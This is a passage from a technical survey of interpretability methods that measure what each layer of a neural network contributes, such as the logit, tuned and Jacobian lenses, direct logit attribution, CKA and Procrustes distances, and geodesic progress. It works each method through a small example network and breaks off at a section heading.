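The additive structure of the residual stream does not rule this out. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that later blocks respond non-linearly to what is in the stream, so the architecture alone cannot justify reading a middle state with the final head. Experiments are needed to test whether the readouts are valid.

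The readouts approach the final answer fairly steadily on GPT-2, but only some models behave this way. On the open language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top token was often the current input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured certain tokens. Its token probabilities, averaged over many texts, diverged from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) diverged by 0.0068 bits.

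Belrose and colleagues point to two causes. The additions of later blocks may have an average far from zero, which the lens leaves out even though the head may rely on it. The correlations between coordinates also change gradually with depth and often shift sharply at the last layer.

### The tuned lens and what it may add

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both problems with a translator, a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

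$$q_l^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)).$$

The vector represents the average of the missing additions, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The translator starts as the identity and is trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output, while the model stays frozen. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

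The corrected readouts were much less biased and predicted the next token better. The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. Belrose and colleagues tested whether examples with a greater prediction depth also took the model longer to learn. On a duplicate-question detection task, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

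They also checked that the lens reads features the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions with the most influence on the lens, erased them one at a time from the model's state, and measured the change in the model's output. The directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

However, a translator is still a trained probe, with the model's own final answer as its target. Training toward this target rewards the translator for predicting what later blocks will compute, even if, as Belrose and colleagues argue, it doesn't reward learning more than the model has learned. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* objects that regression-based lenses pick up concepts that usually accompany the current one by the final layer, including some that the later layers have yet to compute. For example, if a state containing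 "basketball" usually leads to a final state about arenas, the translator may produce "arena" from a state that contains only "basketball".

A translator can also compensate for information that a state lacks. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top tokens were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions. They conclude that early layers guess from word statistics. But a translator trained on an uninformative state would also predict common tokens, because it could do no better than use overall token frequencies. Gupta and colleagues ran further tests of the lens to show that it reflects the content of early states. They checked a different result, on multiple-choice questions, without using the lens. When they copied states from a sentiment task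 into runs on these questions, the model began answering "positive" or "negative" at about the depth where the lens had indicated a transition.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* replaces the learned translator with an average derivative:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad q_l^{J} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)).$$

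The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onward. A derivative measures how a small change in the state would affect the final states, so it is less prone to picking up concepts that only tend to occur together. Because the average includes later positions, this Jacobian lens shows what the model is disposed to output at some point, not only its next token. The review of the paper attributes most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to that difference. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's readouts are mostly uninterpretable.

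### Splitting the final score among the blocks

The second measurement starts from the final state, which is the sum of the starting state and every block's addition. Many recent models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides a state by its root mean square $\rho(h)$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With the gains written as a vector $\gamma$ and the row of $W_U$ for token $y$ as $w_y$, the token's logit is

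$$s_y = \frac{w_y \cdot (\gamma \odot h_L)}{\rho(h_L)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Replacing $h_L$ in the numerator with the sum of its parts gives

$$s_y = D_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} D_l, \qquad D_l = \frac{w_y \cdot (\gamma \odot f_l(h_{l-1}))}{\rho(h_L)}.$$

$D_0$ is the same expression for the starting state. $D_l$ is the direct contribution of block $l$, and the technique is called direct logit attribution.

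The parts of a single block's contribution can have opposite signs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the formula to each sublayer of a model whose prompt forbids a certain word. In the last layers, the attention sublayers lowered the word's logit while the MLP sublayers raised it. In one case from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), features related to verifying and checking contributed +3.5 logits in the final layer, but other features offset most of that, leaving a total of only +0.7.

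Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a block can add a lot to one token's logit without affecting the output if it adds the same amount to all the others. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, therefore subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. Taking the difference between two tokens' logits also removes the shared amount. The contributions are still not shares of probability after either step, because softmax is not linear.

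### Where normalisation breaks the sum

The direct contributions add up only because they all use the same denominator, $\rho(h_L)$, which depends on every block. Taking one block's addition out of the final state would change the denominator, and with it every other term. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compare the direct contribution with the direct effect, which lets the denominator change:

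$$E_l = s_y(h_L) - s_y(h_L - f_l(h_{l-1})).$$

They measured both for individual attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of text. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. To confirm that normalisation caused the gap, they replaced every normalisation, one at a time, with a fixed scaling and fine-tuned the model as they went. The gap fell to zero. In a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation, the gap was 58%.

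McGrath and colleagues equate direct contributions with direct effects, but they hold the normalisation denominator fixed. If it varies, a researcher has to choose between contributions that add up to the score and effects that describe an actual removal from the final state. Without normalisation, the change in a token's logit from one logit-lens readout to the next would also equal the direct contribution $D_l$, but each readout divides by the size of its own state, so the two generally differ.

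### Credit that later blocks cancel

Direct contributions leave out any effect a block has through later blocks. They therefore can't measure a layer's total causal effect, although Nguyen recommends this kind of decomposition for that purpose. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes how the error arises for attention heads. Later attention can amplify or cancel what a head wrote, and cancellation can even give the direct score the wrong sign. A later MLP can also turn a vector that doesn't contribute to the answer into one that supports it. The error is largest for early layers.

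Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced a case of cancellation in a four-layer language model. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in a later state $a$ with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention sublayer. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer wrote in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output and together removed about 91% of it. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the six heads, most of the erasure stopped.

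Direct logit attribution still gave the first head substantial credit. For a prompt about something in a cupboard that ended "either on the top or on the", it credited the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues then fed the head unrelated text, and its direct contribution barely changed, so the head couldn't have been using the prompt to choose the word. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which can cancel contributions that stay the same across prompts. Their evidence comes from a single head in a small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

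### Relative norm and cosine

Two cheaper indicators ignore the output head altogether and compare a block's addition with the stream it joins. Csordás and colleagues compute its relative norm $r_l$ and its cosine $c_l$:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(h_{l-1}) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1} \rVert}, \qquad c_l = \frac{f_l(h_{l-1}) \cdot h_{l-1}}{\lVert f_l(h_{l-1}) \rVert\,\lVert h_{l-1} \rVert}.$$

The size of an addition relative to the stream matters because each sublayer normalises the stream before using it. A vector of length 10 can considerably change the direction of a stream of length 20, but it hardly affects one of length 500. Streams tend to grow as additions accumulate, so a late block has to write longer vectors to have the same influence. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages writing longer vectors.

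The cosine is easy to interpret if every feature has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A value near zero then suggests that the block writes new features, a negative value suggests that it erases existing ones, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens them. For example, a layer that doubles every activation has a relative norm and a cosine of 1.

Csordás and colleagues caution that real features may not be so separate. Transformers are thought to store more features than they have coordinates (superposition). The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so a new feature that overlaps with an old one may look like strengthening or erasing. A block may also erase one feature while writing another, and the cosine won't show the new one. If the stream is $(4, 0)$ and the block adds $(-1, 1)$, the cosine is −0.71, which suggests erasing, although half of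 the change is new. Opposite changes can also cancel. Adding $(1, -1)$ to a stream of $(1, 1)$ gives a cosine of zero, which suggests a new feature, although the block has only doubled one existing feature and deleted the other.

A few large values, in particular coordinates or at particular token positions, can dominate both indicators. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two coordinates with such high variance that they hid the gradual drift in the others. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the first token's state grew from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, far more than at other positions, so averaging over all tokens would exaggerate that layer's relative norm.

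### The example network under all four measurements

The example network's readout has no normalisation. Multiplying the readout's sum by the correct label gives a margin, which is positive when the provisional answer is right and zero when the sum favours neither label.

| $a$ | $b$ | Margin at start | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
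| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Readout accuracy | | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Each change in the margin is a block's direct contribution to the correct answer. Its average, with the two indicators, is:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average direct contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative norm | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
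| Cosine with the stream | 0 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Block 1 raises the margin by 1 in every case. Blocks 2 and 3 each raise it by 1 in two cases and lower it by 1 in the other two, so their average contribution is zero. But accuracy depends only on whether a margin is positive, zero or negative. Block 3 lowers two margins from 2 to 1, which doesn't affect accuracy, and raises two from 0 to 1, which turns coin tosses into correct answers. It therefore adds 25 points of accuracy, as many as block 1. Block 2 turns one right answer and one wrong answer into coin tosses, so accuracy stays the same. The two erasing blocks reduce the variance of the margin from 2 to 1 and then to 0, which an average contribution can't show.

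The relative norms rank the blocks differently for a reason unrelated to the answer. Every block adds a vector of length 1, and block 2 scores lower only because the stream is longest when it acts. Because the features here are perpendicular, the cosines correctly show that block 1 writes something new and the others erase, but they don't show whether the erasing helps.

The tuned lens would give an accuracy of 50% at the start and 100% after each of the three blocks. After block 1, its translator can discard $a$ and $b$ by itself, so the accuracies don't show what blocks 2 and 3 do. They could even fail to show what block 1 does. If the case $a = b = -1$ never occurred, $a + b - 1$ would equal the network's final sum in the three remaining cases, and the tuned lens would score 100% at the start, before any multiplication.

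If RMSNorm, with all gains equal to 1, were added before the final sum, the direct contributions would become 1.73, 0 and 0, which add up to the new final margin of 1.73. The average direct effects would be 1.73, 0.51 and 0.51, plus 0.73 for the starting state, or 3.48 in total. Blocks 2 and 3 would now have nonzero average direct effects because any input left in the final state lengthens that state, and normalisation then shrinks the coordinate that holds the label.

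## Measuring how far a layer changes the representation

The relative norm and cosine compare a block's addition with the stream coordinate by coordinate, so they work only when every layer has the same coordinates. In many image networks, the layers differ in width, and no unit in one layer corresponds to a particular unit in another. Representational distance avoids this problem by comparing how two layers arrange the same set of inputs.

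### Comparing layers through shared inputs

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the representations of two layers, with a row for each of the same $m$ inputs. We first subtract the mean of each column, then take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Both are $m \times m$, however many units the layers have. If both layers respond similarly to cats and dogs but differently to trucks, their Gram matrices will be alike even if no unit in one layer matches a unit in the other.

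Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare the two matrices with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the Gram matrices are proportional and 0 when no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. A variant replaces the dot product with a similarity that decreases with distance. Kornblith and colleagues found that this rarely changed the results, but they can depend on the variant's bandwidth, which sets how quickly the similarity decreases. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational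 similarity across datasets* (2024), a narrow bandwidth, which emphasises close neighbours, gave a noticeably different pattern from linear CKA.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an older approach. It finds the weighted sum of units in $X$ and the weighted sum of units in $Y$ that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One similarity score is the average squared correlation,

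$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2,$$

where $p$ is the number of units in the smaller layer.

Procrustes distance instead rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give it in a Euclidean and an angular form:

$$d_P = \min_{Q}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F, \qquad \theta_P = \arccos\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}.$$

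Here $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the layers differ in width, the researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower layer's matrix. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) confirms that this still gives a proper distance.

The measures ignore different changes:

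| Measure | Shift of all inputs | Rotation or reflection | Scaling the whole layer | Any invertible linear mixing of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA similarity | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |
| Procrustes, angular | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |
| Procrustes, Euclidean | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | Counted |

These choices determine which changes to the representation count. A layer that doubles every activation has a relative norm of 1, but CKA detects no change. If a layer shrinks one feature and leaves the others alone, CKA detects the change but CCA does not.

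One argument for CCA is that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible mixing, so the mixing doesn't change what the network can compute. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and that these scales are consistent across networks trained from different starting points. They also prove that a measure that ignores such mixing can't tell layers apart when they have at least as many units as there are inputs and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, because some invertible mixing then turns any layer's representation into any other's.

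"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested measures of similarity between layers on ten copies of a 10-layer image network, trained from different random starts. The test was whether each layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best CCA variant 15.1%. But on transformers, all the measures passed the test, and one CCA variant did slightly better than linear CKA.

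### Distances that can be added up

To add up the steps of successive layers, a researcher needs a distance rather than a similarity. A distance function $d$ is a metric if it meets three conditions:

- $d(X,Y) = 0$ exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are equivalent, meaning that they differ only in ways the measure ignores.
- $d(X,Y) = d(Y,X)$.
- $d(X,Z) \le d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z)$, the triangle inequality.

Linear regression fails the second condition, because predicting $X$ from $Y$ is not the same as predicting $Y$ from $X$. The distance $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ fails the third. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, treated as vectors, and for a small angle $\theta$ in radians, $1 - \cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$. Halving the angle therefore divides the distance by about four. If ten layers each turn the Gram matrix by 9 degrees in the same direction, the ten distances add up to only 0.12,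 although the distance between the first and last states is 1.

Williams and colleagues repair this by using the angle itself:

$$d(X,Y) = \arccos \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y).$$

This is angular CKA. To see that it obeys the triangle inequality, scale the three Gram matrices to length one and call them $x$, $y$ and $z$. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between $x$ and $y$, and $\beta$ the angle between $y$ and $z$. Then $x = y\cos\alpha + u\sin\alpha$ and $z = y\cos\beta + v\sin\beta$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one and are perpendicular to $y$. Since $u \cdot v \ge -1$,

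$$x \cdot z = \cos\alpha\cos\beta + (u\cdot v)\sin\alpha\sin\beta \ge \cos(\alpha+\beta),$$

so the angle between $x$ and $z$ is at most $\alpha + \beta$.

Violations also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues tested a similar uncorrected measure, one minus a regularised average correlation, on the first layers of 2,000 image networks. They found that about 10% of the 100,000 randomly sampled pairs were involved in at least one violation. They expected violations to be most common among representations that are close together, as those of neighbouring layers usually are.

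Adding up steps also requires the distance to be rectifiable, which means that the distance between two points equals the length of the shortest path between them, measured by adding up ever smaller steps. Any extra length in a network's path then comes from a detour. *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for this property with a metric that is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others. This metric meets all three conditions, but dividing one layer's work among ten layers would raise the total from 1 to 10 without changing the start or the end.

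Angular CKA and the angular Procrustes distance in the form above are both rectifiable because each is the length of an arc on a sphere. Some versions of the Procrustes distance first rescale the data so that its directions have more equal variances. These versions are valid metrics, but Lange and colleagues point out that the usual shortest path then passes through points that don't correspond to any rescaled representation.

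### A shortcut for uncorrelated features

CKA is easy to calculate when both layers carry the same uncorrelated features at different strengths. Suppose that the columns of $Z$ hold features with mean zero and variance one, uncorrelated over the $m$ inputs, so that $Z^\top Z = mI$. One layer multiplies feature $i$ by $s_i$ and the other by $t_i$. Then $X^\top Y$ has the entries $m s_i t_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the variances $v_i = s_i^2$ and $w_i = t_i^2$,

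$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{m^2\sum_i s_i^2t_i^2}{m\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^4}\;m\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^4}} = \frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

CKA is thus the cosine between the two vectors of feature variances, and angular CKA is the angle between them. A missing feature has variance zero. The features don't need to correspond to individual units, because CKA ignores rotations. The corresponding cosine for the angular Procrustes distance is $\sum_i\sqrt{v_iw_i}\,/\sqrt{\sum_i v_i\sum_i w_i}$.

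This is a special case of a formula from Kornblith and colleagues, which weights the overlap between each pair of principal components (the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance) by the product of their variances.

### Choosing inputs and correcting for bias

For image networks, the researcher must decide how to handle the grid of positions. If they flatten it into columns, a measure that ignores rotations and reflections also ignores any scrambling of the positions, because reordering columns is a kind of rotation or reflection. Williams and colleagues suggest treating each position in each image as a separate row, which preserves the spatial arrangement but requires both layers to have the same grid. Averaging each feature over the image works for grids of different sizes but discards information about location.

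The choice also affects how many inputs the measurement needs. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues, the flattened distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set, while the version that kept positions separate leveled off with fewer images. In general, the more freely a measure can align two representations, the more inputs it needs to avoid aligning noise.

CKA from a small sample tends to be too high. Its numerator is, up to a constant, the standard estimate of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. This estimate has a bias of order $1/m$ for $m$ inputs. The bias comes from the diagonal of each Gram matrix, where every input is compared with itself. If two layers have independent random activations and far more units than there are inputs, both Gram matrices are close to a multiple of the identity (apart from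 centring), so CKA is close to 1 even though the layers have nothing in common.

There is an unbiased estimator of HSIC, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) averages HSIC estimates over small batches, which also saves memory. However, the unbiased estimator is not a dot product between two vectors, so it gives no directions or shortest paths. Lange and colleagues therefore derive another estimator that leaves out the diagonal:

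$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Y) = \frac{2}{m(m-3)}\sum_{i>j} K_{ij}L_{ij},$$

where $K$ and $L$ are the centred Gram matrices. This is still a dot product, and they prove that its bias is only of order $1/m^2$. They use it with 1,000 test images.

With this method, Lange and colleagues measured the step from each block to the next in image networks of many depths and widths. Training generally lengthened the steps, especially in shallower networks. Steps were shorter on average in deeper networks, but even very deep networks had a few that were about as long as those in shallow ones, so the change in representation was not spread evenly over the extra layers.

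### Layer-by-layer similarity maps

Researchers often calculate CKA for every pair of layers and display the results as a square grid. A bright region around the diagonal marks a run of layers with similar representations, and a sharp edge marks a layer that changes the representation a lot.

Kornblith and colleagues used such maps to find layers that contributed nothing useful. They made an image network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but further repetition reduced it. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Consistent with this, probe accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

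A map can also reflect the architecture. In a 62-layer residual network, the map had a checkered pattern because states after a residual addition resembled one another, while activations inside the blocks did not. Mixing the two kinds of activation in one map can by itself make neighbouring layers look very different.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found that when a wide or deep residual network was large relative to its training set, a long run of consecutive layers formed one large bright square on the map, a pattern called block structure. These layers preserved and passed on the same dominant principal component. Representations outside the square were often similar across networks of different sizes, but those inside it were particular to each network.

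The layers inside a bright square may still make important changes, because CKA depends mostly on the features with the highest variance. Suppose a layer has one feature with variance 100 and ten with variance 1, and the next layer keeps the first feature but replaces the other ten with new ones. CKA between the two layers is $10{,}000/10{,}010 = 0.999$, an angle of only 2.6 degrees. The angular Procrustes distance is 24.6 degrees, because it does not square the variances. If the network's output depends on the ten small features, CKA misses nearly all of the change that matters. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reported that CKA changed little when low-variance components that probes needed were deleted.

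### Other ways for CKA to mislead

A few unusual inputs can have the same effect as a dominant feature. Suppose two layers each have ten unit-variance features across 1,000 inputs, and the layers have nothing in common, so CKA is 0. If one input's activations are then moved 100 units away from the rest in both layers, along a separate direction, that input alone creates a shared feature with a variance of about 10, and CKA rises to about 0.91. Language models can produce such outliers. Baroni and colleagues found first-token states with very large norms in GPT-2 Medium, and these could dominate a CKA map that uses every token as a row.

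CKA can also stay high when a network's function changes. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with a penalty that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. All the networks were about 98.5% accurate. CKA was 0.976 both between specialised and ordinary networks and among the ordinary networks. Yet on heavily blurred images the specialised networks scored 28.2% and the ordinary ones 31.8%, and the two kinds relied on different groups of units. The study compared networks rather than layers of one network, but the CKA formula is the same. Rotating a representation doesn't change its CKA, so CKA can't distinguish information held in single specialised units from information spread over many.

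Conversely, CKA can change when a network's behaviour barely does. Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed this by altering a network's representations. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how to do this by moving the representations of some inputs without affecting whether a linear classifier can separate the classes. CKA falls more the further they move, even though a classifier may perform equally well before and after. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can also fall when a transformation stretches the distances between inputs unevenly but preserves the order of those distances, so that every input keeps the same nearest neighbours.

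A large step in angular CKA means that the layer rearranged the inputs' high-variance structure, but a layer with a small step may still be needed. Comparing the CKA map with a Procrustes map, and repeating both without the most extreme inputs, would show whether one feature or a few inputs produced the pattern.

### Samplewise cosine and Gromov–Wasserstein distance

In a transformer, where all blocks share one set of coordinates, a simpler comparison may be enough. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, take the cosine between an input's states at two layers, after subtracting each layer's mean, and average it over the inputs:

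$$\mathrm{COS}(l,k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{h_l^{(i)}\cdot h_k^{(i)}}{\lVert h_l^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert h_k^{(i)}\rVert}.$$

This measure is insensitive to changes of scale but sensitive to any rotation. In an image transformer, it followed the same trend across layers as CKA, which ignores rotation. This suggests that residual connections keep rotation between layers small. Each input has the same weight, so one very long state can't dominate the average except by shifting the mean. The separate cosines also show which inputs a layer changes most. On CIFAR-10, similarity stayed high across the later layers, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy. On the much larger ImageNet, the same architecture kept changing its states through all its layers, so redundancy in this sense depends on the task as well as the architecture.

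Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, use a distance that is more permissive than CKA. They compute the distances $D_1(i,k)$ between inputs at one layer and $D_2(j,l)$ at the other, then look for the matching $\pi$ between the two sets of points that best preserves these distances:

$$\mathrm{GW} = \min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\bigl(D_1(i,k)-D_2(j,l)\bigr)^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}.$$

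Maps of this Gromov–Wasserstein distance also contain blocks, whose edges Gao and colleagues treat as candidate boundaries between sub-networks. In BERT models run on Yelp reviews, the distances between inputs began to change markedly at transformer block 9. But when the method compares two layers, it may match an input in one layer to a different input in the other. A layer that only rearranges which input occupies which position therefore has a distance of zero, even though it may have completely changed which inputs are close together.

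### Step lengths in the example network

The features $a$, $b$ and $ab$ have variance one and are uncorrelated over the four cases, so the shortcut applies. The variance vectors are $(1,1,0)$ at the start, then $(1,1,1)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(0,0,1)$ after the three blocks. The angles between them, in degrees, form the network's map of angular CKA:

| | Start | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
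|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 35.3 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| After block 1 | 35.3 | 0 | 35.3 | 54.7 |
| After block 2 | 60.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 45.0 |
| After block 3 | 90.0 | 54.7 | 45.0 | 0 |

Blocks 1, 2 and 3 move the representation by 35.3, 35.3 and 45.0 degrees. Block 1, which computes the answer, moves it exactly as far as block 2, which only erases an input. Block 3 moves it furthest because it removes one of two remaining features, whereas block 2 removes one of three. The steps add up to 115.5 degrees, but the first and last states are 90 degrees apart, so the representation takes an indirect path between them.

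The map also shows why raw CKA is unsuitable as a basis for distance. Measured by $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$, blocks 1 and 2 each change the representation by 0.18, but the distance from the start to the representation after block 2 is 0.50. This is more than the sum of the two changes, so the measure violates the triangle inequality.

The angular Procrustes distance and the samplewise cosine give the same three angles here, because every feature is either absent or has values of $+1$ and $-1$. The Euclidean Procrustes distance is 2 for every block. CCA similarity, leaving out coordinates that are always zero, is 1 at every step because the larger state always contains the features of the smaller one, so this measure shows no change at any block. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the initial state and the state after block 2 is zero because the four inputs are at the corners of a square in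 both, even though block 1 has computed the answer.

The four cases are all the possible inputs, so no bias correction is needed. Lange and colleagues leave out the diagonal when working with samples, but doing so here would make all three steps 54.7 degrees.

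## Dividing the distance to the target among the layers

Lange and colleagues take each layer's role to be bringing the representation closer to the desired output, which step lengths do not measure. They start from the intuition that an input and an output are farther apart when the function connecting them is more complex. On this view, the distance a layer covers measures its share of the network's computation.

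### Distance reductions and step lengths

The target is the matrix of correct labels, $T$. Its Gram matrix has a 1 for every pair of images in the same class and a 0 for every other pair. Under angular CKA, a layer has zero distance to the target exactly when it maps all images of a class to one point and the points for different classes are equally far apart.

Let $\delta_l = d(X_l, T)$ be the distance that remains after block $l$. The block's distance reduction is $\delta_{l-1} - \delta_l$, and over a network of $L$ blocks the intermediate terms cancel:

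$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}(\delta_{l-1}-\delta_l) = \delta_0 - \delta_L.$$

The layers' reductions in distance therefore add up exactly to the total reduction, whatever the distance function. Dividing each layer's reduction by the total gives shares that sum to 100%. A layer that moves the representation away from the target has a negative share.

Step lengths add up to the length of the path instead. By the triangle inequality, no layer can reduce the distance to the target by more than the length of its step. A layer that takes a long step but reduces the distance only slightly has moved mostly sideways relative to the target.

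### Progress and deviation

To describe the sideways movement, Lange and colleagues compare each step with the geodesic from the layer's starting point to the target. Under angular CKA, representations are points on a sphere, so the geodesic is an arc. If $x$ and $t$ are the centred Gram matrices of the current representation and the labels, scaled to length one, and $\omega$ is the angle between them, the point at fraction $u$ of the way is

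$$\gamma(u) = \frac{\sin((1-u)\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,x + \frac{\sin(u\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,t.$$

The Procrustes family has exact geodesics too, and *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses those of a closely related distance.

Lange and colleagues find the point on the geodesic that is nearest to the layer's output. The distance from the layer's starting point to that nearest point is the layer's progress $p$, and the distance from the nearest point to the actual output is its deviation $q$. Their general algorithm guesses the nearest point as if the space were flat, moves there and repeats until the guess stops changing. On a sphere there is also a direct formula. If a step has length $s$ and makes an angle $\varphi$ with the direction of the target, then

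$$\tan p = \tan s\,\cos\varphi, \qquad \sin q = \sin s\,\sin\varphi.$$

The distance left after the step follows from the same right-angled triangle geometry:

$$\cos\delta_l = \cos(\delta_{l-1}-p)\,\cos q.$$

The reduction in distance equals the progress if there is no deviation. Any deviation leaves the representation further from the target than the nearest point on the geodesic is, so the reduction is smaller than the progress.

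In the example network, the target is the single feature $ab$, with the variance vector $(0,0,1)$. The distances to it are 90.0, 54.7, 45.0 and 0 degrees at the four stages. The blocks then compare as follows, in degrees, with sums of the unrounded values:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | 35.3 | 35.3 | 45.0 | 115.5 |
| Distance reduction | 35.3 | 9.7 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
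| Progress | 35.3 | 19.5 | 45.0 | 99.7 |
| Deviation | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |

Block 2 removes $a$ and keeps $b$, whereas the geodesic from its starting point to the target reduces both inputs at the same rate. The block's step is 60 degrees off the direction of the target. It moves 19.5 degrees along the geodesic but ends 30 degrees away from it, so it finishes only 9.7 degrees closer to the target.

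The progress values add up to 99.7 degrees, although the network covers only 90. Each block's progress is measured along a different geodesic, because a deviation changes the starting point for the next block. Block 3 gets credit for moving straight towards the target from a point that block 2 reached by moving sideways. Progress is therefore useful for describing a single step, but not for dividing a total among layers. Dividing each progress value by their sum would give block 2 a share of 19.5%, while its share of the distance reduction is 10.8%.

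Lange and colleagues also use a version in which the layers' gains add up to the total distance. They project every layer onto one fixed geodesic from the input to the labels and record how far along it each projection lies. The gains in the example network are then 35.3, 19.5 and 35.3 degrees, which sum to 90. This version does not measure how far the layers are from the geodesic, so it does not penalize detours.

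Even the distance reductions depend on the order of the layers. Blocks 2 and 3 do equivalent jobs, since each erases one input, but block 3 gets more than four times as much credit. Swapping the two blocks would swap their credits, because angular CKA gives more credit for erasing the last irrelevant feature than for erasing one of several.

### The paths of trained image networks

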